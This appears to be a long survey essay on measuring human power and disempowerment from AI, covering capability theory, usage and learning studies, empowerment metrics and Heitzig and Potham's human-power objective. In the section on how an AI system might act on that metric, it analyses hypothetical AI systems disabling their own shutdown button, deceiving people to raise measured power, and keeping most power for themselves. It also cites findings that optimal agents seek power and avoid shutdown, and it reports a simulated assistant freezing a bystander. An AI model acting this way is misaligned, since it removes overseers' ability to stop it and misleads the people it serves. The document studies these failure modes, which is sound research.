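The second condition can be hard to satisfy. Say a joiner cares about craft and family, and scores possible lives out of 10 on each. Joinery offers 8 for craft and 5 for family, and a job in a shop offers 6 and 7. Neither is better on both counts, so both are among the joiner's best lives. An AI system then takes over joinery, and compensation lets the joiner work shorter hours in the shop, which raises that life's scores to 6 and 9. The condition still fails, because no life now offers an 8 for craft. London and Heidari keep the scores separate so that a gain in one area does not automatically cancel a loss in another. Their model can therefore capture a loss that a measure of income would miss.

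Read literally, though, the condition forbids too much. London and Heidari count any action that changes a person's resources or circumstances as an interaction, so a more skilled joiner who opened a workshop next door and took all the customers could violate it too. The condition about minimums forbids too little, because an AI system could remove every acceptable life but one and still satisfy it. The two conditions work better as questions for designers than as an automated test, and London and Heidari say they do not currently intend automated use.

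They also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A speaker that plays music on a spoken command gives most people a weak benefit, because it lets them do something new that hardly matters to them. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's basic capacities or the best lives open to them. An AI system that helps someone in the early stages of cognitive decline shop and cook might do both. The number of people who use an AI product is therefore poor evidence of how much it has benefited them.

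The model distinguishes several wrongs that can involve the same device. If a son installs a monitor in his elderly mother's home for her safety, but she values her privacy more, he is being unjustifiably paternalistic. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it, he coerces her, and if he hides what it records, he deceives her. A company that uses the recordings for profit, with no regard for what she wants, may be exploiting her. London and Heidari treat all of these as forms of domination, in which one party has enough control over another's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants, whatever the other person values. This is close to Dahl's idea of power, but Dahl's M requires only the change in what the mother does, while detecting domination also requires knowing what she cares about.

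### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Some of the team work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

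A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines the paper's results with the rounded rates in Anthropic's summary of it:

| What may be distorted | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
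| Value judgements | the user leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | the user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would imply about 76,000 severe cases. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them and that they regretted sending it.

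Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourable ratings than average. Training models only to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or a different kind of user was leaving ratings.

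The classifier is less well tested than it appears. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass that test for every conversation that was not severe. The study also analysed each conversation in isolation. It would miss someone who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again, so its figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude distorts people's judgement more or less than the friends, forums or horoscopes they might otherwise have consulted.

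Its definition also leaves out much of what Sen and Nussbaum wanted to measure. Sharma and colleagues say that situational disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. A user who sends a message that doesn't reflect his or her values still has the capacity to write one that does. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on his or her own values is not disempowered in this sense, and neither is a well-informed subject of a dictator. The study comes closest to measuring a lost capacity in its rating for dependence, which counts someone who cannot get through the day without the AI as a severe case. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

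### Testing assistants and testing people

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests AI assistants directly. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape the future deliberately through action, and it covers six ways an assistant might support that capacity. For each one, a language model wrote 3,000 requests from imaginary users, and an automated process selected 500 that were good and varied. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then marked the answers of 25 AI models, starting each answer at 10 points and deducting some for each fault.

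| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Mean score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | asks for crucial missing information | 24 |
| Avoid value manipulation | respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42 |
| Correct misinformation | points out a false claim in the request | 40 |
| Defer important decisions | leaves a major life choice to the user | 39 |
| Encourage learning | guides a student without giving the answer | 34 |
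| Maintain social boundaries | declines to act as, say, a boyfriend | 33 |

Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94 percent on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 percent. Strengths also varied by developer. Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user and the least likely to respect unusual values. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the assistants people use now.

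To check o3's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human score, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. This gives some support for using o3 as a marker, but it also shows how little people agree on which answers support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and accept that their six behaviours rest on contestable assumptions. An experienced user, for example, may prefer a sensible guess to a clarifying question.

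The benchmark's main limitation is that no real user took part. Each test is a single exchange in English, and a high score doesn't establish that anyone would become more capable.

Experiments on learning provide that kind of evidence for one of the six behaviours. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), randomly assigned classes with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or with no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. The students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The hints seem to have prevented the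 harm without producing a lasting gain, at least over a few sessions in one subject.

Adults may be affected too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the group without it.

Both experiments concern skills that people failed to acquire. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for the loss of an existing skill in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Before four Polish centres introduced AI for some colonoscopies, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies still done without AI was 22.4 percent. The study was not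 a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

Whether a lost skill is a lost capacity depends on what replaces it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, and who seem no worse off. Likewise, a doctor with AI may find more growths than ever. In London and Heidari's notation, however, the ability has moved from c, the doctor's own characteristics, to x, the resources the doctor can get, which other people can withdraw. If the hospital stops paying for the AI, or the supplier raises its price, the doctor may be worse at the job than before using it. Lost skill can thus give a supplier power over its users even while their work improves, which is a reason to test people both with and without the AI.

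### Deprivation and the people at the top

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes how the Alkire-Foster method replaces the data of anyone who is not poor with zeros. Ana has no deprivations, so her row would be all zeros even if she bought every data centre and factory in the country. The index would still be 0.375 as long as the other three people's lives stayed the same.

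A capability theory of justice needs both a metric, which specifies the valuable capacities, and a rule for distributing them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains. Nussbaum's rule is that everyone should reach a threshold level of these capacities, and it sets no general limit on how far anyone may rise above it. The same encyclopedia's *Global Ethics* reports that the philosopher Alison Jaggar has criticised Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal relations of power.

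Nussbaum's list partly answers this, because it includes effective participation in the political choices that govern one's life. If a few people make all of those choices, everyone else should fall below the threshold. The index registers this only if the cutoff for politics depends on whether people's votes can change a decision, not merely on whether they may vote. Even then, it would not show who had gained the influence that others had lost. A country could get the same score whether its decisions were made by one ruler, a thousand families or an AI system that nobody could overrule.

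## Measures that count attainable goals without ranking them

Nussbaum's list of capacities and the cutoffs in a poverty index both depend on someone's judgement about what matters in a human life. Some AI researchers have tried to measure power without making that judgement. A goal-neutral measure counts the goals a person can attain and treats no goal as more important than another. To use one, a researcher needs a model of what people can do and what would happen if they did it.

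### Empowerment and average attainable value

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a single quantity that describes how well placed any organism is. A bacterium does well where there is a lot of sugar, a chimpanzee when it ranks high in its group, and a person with money in the bank. In each case, they argued, the advantage is having more options. They defined *empowerment* as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later perceives, measured in bits:

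E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) × p(s|a) × log₂ (p(s|a) ÷ p(s))

Here A is an action or sequence of actions, and S is what the agent perceives afterwards. I(A; S) is how much one could learn about the action from the perception, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions.

Suppose a panel has four buttons. If each button lights a different lamp, the person at the panel has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three results are possible, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the lamps come on at random whatever the person presses, empowerment is zero.

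It is sometimes unclear whether two actions have different results. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The same page ends up in view, but the reader feels a different hand move. They count only the differences that the agent perceives. This suits their study of how sensors and limbs might evolve together, but it would give a person more empowerment for every difference they can notice, however trivial.

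Empowerment is hard to calculate in complicated settings, but researchers can estimate it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimated it from records of what agents did in small test environments. Their estimates differed from direct calculations by 0.7 to 28 percent. A language model given only the definition and the data did worse, because it tended to confuse variety in outcomes with control over them.

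Another approach measures an agent's power as the average value of the best result it can reach, taken over many possible goals. This measure is associated with *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether AI agents that pursue their goals as well as possible would tend to seek power. They proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most goals make it best for the agent to keep a range of options open. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (an MDP is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions) defends the measure on the grounds that "power" in everyday speech often means the ability to achieve goals in general.

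For example, suppose every outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent always picks the best outcome it can reach. On average, the agent gets 0.5 if it can reach only one outcome, 0.75 if it can reach three, and 0.9 if it can reach nine.

The essay *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects that these figures depend on how one draws the values. Suppose the only goal considered gives a value of 1 to one outcome and 0 to everything else. An agent that can reach only that outcome then has a power of 1, and an agent that can reach a thousand others but not that one has a power of 0. Anyone who uses the measure has to choose a distribution of goals, and that choice can amount to deciding which outcomes matter.

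### Heitzig and Potham's metric

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed that AI systems should aim to protect and increase human power, which requires a way to measure it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived a revised metric from explicit axioms. They object that empowerment, measured as a number of bits between actions and perceptions, has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals.

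In their metric, a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as being a qualified nurse. For each goal, the calculation starts with C, the discounted chance that the person attains it:

- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If it doesn't hold yet, C is γ times the average value of C at the next moment, where γ is a number below 1.
- If time runs out before the person attains the goal, C is 0.

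Suppose γ is 0.9 a year. Someone who is certain to qualify as a nurse in three years has a C of 0.9³, or 0.73, for that goal. If half of all trainees fail and cannot try again, C is 0.36.

The average comes from a model of how the person would act if they had that goal, including their likely mistakes and what they don't know. The model also covers how other people and the AI system would act. Modeling behavior this way can make a large difference. For example, a person who has one attempt to open a safe with a million possible codes, and doesn't know the right one, has an empowerment of 1 bit, because one action opens the safe and the others leave it shut. Heitzig and Potham's metric uses the person's chance of opening it, which is one in a million, so the person has practically no power over the safe.

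A person's individual power, I, combines the chances for all their possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person can be sure of attaining whichever of k goals they choose, and no others are possible, I is log₂ k. Leaving out delays, the formula gives these results with an exponent of 2:

| Situation | Sum of squared chances | Power in bits |
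|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 |
| One outcome that happens whatever the person does | 1 | 0 |
| Four outcomes, equally likely whatever the person does | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 |

In the second row, a person who wants a particular outcome can choose the right coin but has only a half chance of getting that outcome. With an exponent of 1, this would count as 1 bit, the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. A higher exponent gives more weight to goals a person can reliably attain.

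Heitzig and Potham chose 2 partly for its symmetry. A person with full control over four outcomes has 2 bits, and a person with no control over four equally likely outcomes has −2 bits. A person whose outcome is fixed has 0 bits, halfway between the two.

### The axioms behind the formula

The shape of the formula for individual power follows from seven axioms, which limit it step by step:

| Axiom | What it requires | What it adds to the formula |
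|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to | every goal gets the same treatment |
| Continuity and increase | a better chance at any goal means more power | power rises smoothly with each chance |
| Independence | a goal with the same chance in two situations doesn't affect which is better | with the two axioms above, power depends on a sum of one term for each goal |
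| Unreachable goals | adding a goal with no chance changes nothing | a chance of 0 contributes 0 |
| Reliability | moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | the terms rise ever more steeply |
| Delay | reducing all chances by the same factor doesn't change any ranking | each term is C raised to a power above 1 |
| Composition | power over two unconnected parts of life adds up | the logarithm |

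The composition axiom is the easiest to check. If someone can choose between two jobs and, separately, among four places to live, there are eight combinations. Log₂ 8 is 3 bits, the sum of 1 bit for the jobs and 2 bits for the places.

The reliability axiom is more debatable. Suppose a person has a 90 percent chance of keeping a shop job and a 10 percent chance of becoming a painter, whichever they choose to pursue. Their power is log₂ (0.81 + 0.01), or about −0.3 bits. If both chances were 50 percent, it would be −1 bit. The axiom therefore favours the first situation, even for someone who would much prefer the better chance of becoming a painter. This also follows from neutrality, because the metric cannot give painting more weight.

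More than one formula satisfies the axioms for C, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons. Neutrality is a more important assumption, and the mathematics derives its consequences without justifying it.

Their reasons for avoiding a list of capacities are mostly practical. They note that London and Heidari's model requires a list of "fundamental capabilities", which is hard to compile, and that an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. They think an AI system can more reliably infer which states of the world are possible, which actions lead to them and how people tend to behave. They also don't want the system to rely on guesses about what people currently want, because goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty from behaviour.

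These are good reasons for an engineer, who has to build a system that works with the information it has. They don't show that all goals matter equally, and someone using the metric to study society may have information that the AI system lacks.

Counting possible goals has one clear advantage over asking people what they want. As long as the set of goals includes being an engineer, the metric reflects a woman's low chance of becoming one, even if she has stopped wanting to.

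### Adding up power across people

To get a score for a whole population, P, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ (xi) determines how much the score falls when power is unequal. The table uses ξ = 1, and compares the score with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on the number of goals each person can attain:

| Individual power in bits | Goals each person can attain | P | HHI |
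|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 3 | 5,000 |
| 7 and 1 | 128 and 2 | 0.98 | 9,697 |
| 4, 4 and 4 | 16 each | 2.4 | 3,333 |
| 4, 4 and 100 | 16, 16 and about 10³⁰ | 3 | about 10,000 |

The first two rows have the same total of 8 bits, but the unequal row scores much lower. The person with 7 bits adds only 1/128 to the sum, while the person with 1 bit adds 1/2, so the score depends mostly on whoever has the fewest bits.

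The last row shows why P does not measure concentration. One of the axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, and a person with 100 bits is close enough to all-powerful that the score stays at 3. By the HHI, this population is almost as concentrated as possible. Heitzig and Potham intended this result. They mainly worry that people might lose power, and they did not want the most powerful to carry much weight in the score. They suggest reading P as the negative of a population's total disempowerment.

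The score also falls when a population grows. Adding a third person with 4 bits lowers it from 3 to 2.4, although nobody has lost anything. The score can therefore be used to compare outcomes for the same people, but not to compare a small country with a large one. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems, which resemble those in population ethics, when the metric covers very large groups.

P can still fall when people lose political influence. Suppose three people have to live under one of two laws, and each is equally likely to want either. If one of them rules alone, the ruler always gets the law they want and the other two each get theirs half the time. With an exponent of 2, the ruler has 1 bit and the others have −1 each, so P is −2.2. If all three vote and the majority decides, each gets the law they want with probability 3/4 and has about 0.17 bits. P rises to −1.4 because two people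 have gained influence. Like the Alkire-Foster index, though, P hardly changes when the person at the top gains more.

An observer looking for concentrated power would therefore need to examine the individual figures as well as P. Even the individual figures describe only power to bring about outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham say they have not investigated people's ability to influence how much power others have.

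### Protection for the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham (2025) preferred ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice. If one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gain to a single other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for the loss. The 2026 paper generalises this. When everyone starts with 1 bit, one person's loss of that bit outweighs any gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others.

With ξ = 1, that means only one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and an AI system can raise two of them to 3 bits by taking away the third person's only choice. The sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the score improves. Ruling this out for 8 billion people who each start with 1 bit would require a ξ of about 33, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person in the world. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme,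 and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. In a large population, however, ξ = 1 protects people less than such rights normally would.

The full objective also combines power over time and across uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum is over future moments, u is the number of steps ahead, and γᵣ gives later moments less weight. E is the average over possible futures. The parameters η (eta) and ρ (rho) penalise swings over time and uncertainty. With both set to 1 and no discounting, two periods with scores of 3 and 3 give an L of 2, while scores of 1 and 5 give 0.9. An AI system following this objective would usually avoid making people powerless now in return for much more power later.

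### The counting problem

Heitzig and Potham's metric needs a set of possible goals, and its result can depend on how finely someone divides them. Suppose the only goals Ana can attain are buying each of eight brands of washing liquid. Ben can attain four goals: eating, moving about, speaking freely and voting. If each is certain to attain whichever of these goals they choose, Ana has log₂ 8, or 3 bits of power, and Ben has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the metric counts Ana as more powerful.

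If we merge the eight brands into a single goal, "having washing liquid", Ana has 0 bits and Ben still has 2, though nothing about their lives has changed. The axioms don't determine which version is right, because they require only that every possible state of the world satisfies at least one goal in the set.

The problem also affects comparisons over time. A person who can attain all twelve goals has log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Suppose a government abolishes elections and free speech while shops introduce three new brands. The person can now attain 13 goals, or 3.70 bits, so their measured power rises. The protection for a person's last choice doesn't prevent this, because this person still has many brands to choose from. If someone's last choice were between two kinds of washing liquid, it would get as much protection as a choice between staying with an employer and leaving.

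Dividing goals more finely leaves comparisons between people unchanged if every goal is divided equally. For example, if every goal becomes ten more specific goals that are just as easy to attain, everyone gains 3.3 bits. Dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the comparisons. This is hard to avoid because a shop's catalogue distinguishes thousands of products, while a constitution may contain only one right to vote.

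Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader, and that this could distort the metric by mistake or through manipulation. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state in the model of the world a goal. Nobody would then have to draw up a separate set of goals, and in some cases the calculation would be simpler.

With this approach, whoever decides what the model of the world records still affects who counts as powerful. Suppose we count only the final states that a person can choose. Ben can do or not do each of his four activities, which gives 16 combinations, or 4 bits. Ana's eight brands give 8 states, or 3 bits, if she can have only one of them, so Ben is now ahead. But if she can have any combination of brands, there are 256 states, or 8 bits. If the model records only whether she has washing liquid, there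 are two states, or 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham raised a similar objection in their earlier paper, from 2025. They considered treating single final states as goals but decided against it, partly because the resulting set of goals would cause problems when someone refined the model. The 2026 paper also warns that the choice of goals and the model's level of detail could lead to convenient but inaccurate results.

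Another reply is to weight the goals. The 2025 paper considers weights for how plausible each goal is, and the 2026 paper suggests replacing the plain sum with an average based on beliefs about what people want. If each of Ana's brands has a weight of 1/8 and each of Ben's goals a weight of 1, she has 0 bits and he has 2, as most people would expect. But someone has to choose those weights, and the measure is no longer goal-neutral.

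The weights could instead come from data about what people want, and Heitzig and Potham hope that language models' knowledge of human goals will help define the set of goals. But how often people pursue a goal is a poor guide to its importance. Most people buy washing liquid more often than they vote, so weights based on frequency could make the problem worse.

Some conclusions hold under different weights. Heitzig and Potham modelled a world with many yes-or-no features, each controlled by someone who will toss a coin unless paid one unit to decide a particular way. A person with 3 units whose goal specifies five features can pay for three of them, and has a 1 in 4 chance that the other two come out right. If an AI system has an even number of units to divide between two people, an equal split is best in this model whether all goals have the same weight, specific goals have less weight,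 or specific goals have much more. But these weights depend only on how many features a goal specifies, not on which ones, so the result doesn't help compare the importance of different choices, such as a vote and a brand of washing liquid.

### How an AI system might act on the metric

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI system would do in several simple situations if it tried to increase their metric. They want the system to maximise the metric only "softly", favouring higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, because the metric may miss an important aspect of power.

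Such a system would limit the number of options it offers people. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one they want 95 percent of the time, and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. With an exponent of 2, the best menu has 18 options. The person picks the right one only 53 percent of the time, but has 2.3 bits of power, compared with 0.9 for two options and 1.4 for a hundred. Counting the options on the menu would not capture the power lost when the menu grows beyond 18.

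The system would also ask people to confirm some commands. If a person presses the wrong one of two buttons 10 percent of the time, and each step of waiting reduces the value of a goal by 1 percent, the system should ask once, which raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice was best in the 2025 version of the calculation, which treated delay differently. When it can, the system would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan better.

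A measure designed to protect human power could still lead an AI system to deny people the choice of switching it off. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to let people pause it in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. In one of their examples, people have 100 units of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working only if the chance that someone will press it at any step is below about 1 in 11.

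The system might also deceive people. In one example from the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or not. If only one cooperates, that person has a 1/3 chance of attaining their goal and the other is certain to attain theirs. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance. Each person will cooperate only if they expect the other not to, so the system can get the best score by leading both to expect that the other won't cooperate. Sharma and colleagues would count such false beliefs as disempowerment, but here they increase measured power. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other and how the system expects them to behave.

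The aversion to inequality doesn't always prevent concentration. If each unit of a resource gives its owner 1 bit, the system splits 8 units equally between two people, because 4 bits each scores higher than 7 and 1. But if m units give m² bits, a second unit is worth more than the first. With only 1 unit to divide, giving it all to one person leaves the two with 1 and 0 bits, for a score of −0.58. Splitting it gives each person a quarter of a bit, for a score of −0.75, so the system would give everything to one person.

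The score leaves out the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI system that opens boxes of switches, each controlling some part of the world. People can read fewer than half of the switches' labels. The system gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, so it ends up with more power than they have. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this matters if people gain power too. It clearly matters for a measure of concentration, because a single AI system would hold most of the power in that world.

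People who depend on such a system can also look more powerful than they are. If it grants someone's every request, that person gets the same score as someone who could attain the same goals alone. To correct for this, Heitzig and Potham propose that the system assume a small probability, at each step, that it will break down or even turn against people. Help that people can't replace would then count for less.

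### Tests in simulated worlds

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper contains no experiments, but their 2025 paper reports one in a gridworld, a small board on which simulated agents move from square to square. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

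This shows that a system can learn to help someone without knowing what they want, at least in a very simple case. It did not test the formula for adding up power across people, because there was only one person.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens when there are two. They used a version of Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment instead of Heitzig and Potham's metric. In their gridworlds of five squares by five, an AI assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. For each type of assistant they generated 100 layouts, and the table gives the percentage in which the bystander lost power:

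| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Although the assistants had no incentive to harm the bystander, some blocked its way with boxes or parked on the square it was trying to reach. When Yang and colleagues let assistants freeze the bystander, one trained to pursue the user's goal did so repeatedly. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment had less incentive to freeze the bystander, because its calculations already treated the bystander's movements as random.

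Comparing the trained assistant with a random one affects what counts as a loss. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left it there. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tested a joint assistant, which maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts where each person had to pick up a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user attained fewer goals. A sum is also the same whether one person has 7 bits and the other has 1 or each has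 4, so it lacks the protection for the less powerful person that Heitzig and Potham built into their formula.

In both sets of tests, the outcomes counted were positions on a grid. The researchers counted each square once and never had to decide whether two squares amounted to the same goal.

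## Whether a measure of concentration needs an account of human capacities

Outside a gridworld, someone has to decide whether two outcomes count as the same goal, and whether one matters more than the other. An observer who only wants to know whether a few people are gaining most of the power might hope to avoid these decisions. Whether they can depends on what makes a measure well-defined.

### Three senses of "well-defined"

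A measure is *computable* if two people who start from the same stated inputs get the same number. It is *stable* if the number stays the same when someone describes the same facts differently. It is *faithful* if it rises when, and only when, the outcome people fear gets closer.

A measure of concentration can be computed without an account of human capacities. The HHI of chip ownership requires only the owners' shares, and Heitzig and Potham's metric requires only a model of the world and a set of goals. An index built on a list of capacities can also be computed once someone has written the list.

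Stability is harder to achieve. Dividing washing liquid into eight brands changed who counted as powerful, and the same problem affects power over others. An employer who decides what staff wear controls one thing, or five if shoes, shirts, trousers, hats and jewellery count separately. But a list of capacities doesn't solve this by itself. Someone who lacks only work and political participation, two of four equally weighted capacities, has half of the possible deprivations. If researchers split health, another of the four, into physical and mental health and weight all five entries equally, the same person has two fifths. An agreed way of dividing things up makes a measure stable. A list of capacities can provide one, but so can money for market shares or a parliament's agenda for votes.

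An account of capacities might be indispensable in the sense that a measure can't be faithful without one. People fear being poor, having to obey, or having no say, rather than a high HHI itself, and a measure can track one of these without tracking the others. Macpherson made this kind of argument about the worker who pays for access to a workshop. He thought the Hobbesian figures were accurate but left out what the worker had lost.

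### From three axioms to counting

Anyone who wants to compare people's options without valuing them has little choice about how to do it. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing menus from which a person picks one option:

- *No choice:* any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
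- *Some choice:* a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change which offers more freedom.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it simply counts the options.

Suppose two menus each offer two ways to spend a free hour. One offers voting or speaking at a public meeting, and the other offers a trip to buy brand A or brand B of washing liquid.

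1. By the first axiom, a menu with only voting offers the same freedom as a menu with only brand A. Adding the meeting to both shows that "voting or the meeting" equals "brand A or the meeting".
2. A menu with only the meeting also equals a menu with only brand B. Adding brand A to both shows that "brand A or the meeting" equals "brand A or brand B".
3. So "voting or the meeting" offers the same freedom as "brand A or brand B".
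4. By the second axiom, "brand B or brand C" offers more freedom than brand B alone. Adding brand A to both shows that three brands offer more freedom than two, and therefore more than voting or the meeting.

James Foster, co-inventor of the Alkire-Foster poverty index, traced the problem to the first axiom, which says that being able only to vote and being able only to buy brand A offer equal freedom. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) first weakened the second axiom, so that an extra option might leave freedom unchanged. The only rankings left were counting and a trivial one on which all menus offer equal freedom. He then weakened independence as well, so that it applied only to adding options, which allowed rankings that count up to some limit, such as five options, and ignore the rest. None of these rankings lets voting count for more than washing liquid, because they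 all still satisfy the first axiom.

Sen disputed that axiom in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), his reply to Pattanaik and Xu and other critics. Foster gives an example based on Sen's work, in which one menu has three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another has three that are bad, awful and dismal. If freedom is measured by counting options, the two menus offer the same amount. Sen holds that nobody can judge how much freedom a menu offers without considering what people value and have reason to value.

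Defenders of counting can answer that the second menu offers just as much choice, only among worse things. Ordinary usage gives this answer some support. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two otherwise identical patients. When asked which menu gave more freedom of choice, a large majority answered as if they were counting hospitals. When asked which menu was better overall, participants most commonly used rules based on the hospitals' quality. Over 80 percent also preferred, at least once, a menu they thought offered more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. So people seem to distinguish the amount of choice from the quality of the options, and to value both. But every option was a hospital, so the survey does not show whether people would count a vote and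 a bottle of washing liquid as equal.

Foster's own interpretation of the theorem seems right. An observer who knows only that the options differ can do no better than count them, but observers of a real society usually know much more.

### Traffic lights and religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar objection to counting restrictions. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), he compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Suppose a British city has a million drivers who each stop at ten red lights a day, and Albania's ban stops 100,000 people from attending a weekly service. The lights restrict 10 million acts a day and the ban about 14,000, so a simple count makes the lights 700 times as restrictive. Taylor thought such a result absurd, because religion matters to people in a way that an uninterrupted drive does not.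 He concluded that judgements about freedom depend on judgements about which purposes are significant.

*A Measure of Freedom* (1999), by the philosopher Ian Carter, gives the fullest defence of measuring freedom without such judgements. Carter argues that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning that being free is valuable as such, and not only being free to do certain things. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, supports this with Isaiah Berlin's remark that a man struggling against his chains need not know what he will do without them. People are also poor judges of which options they will need later. A list of important freedoms drawn up in 1900 would not have included access to a computer.

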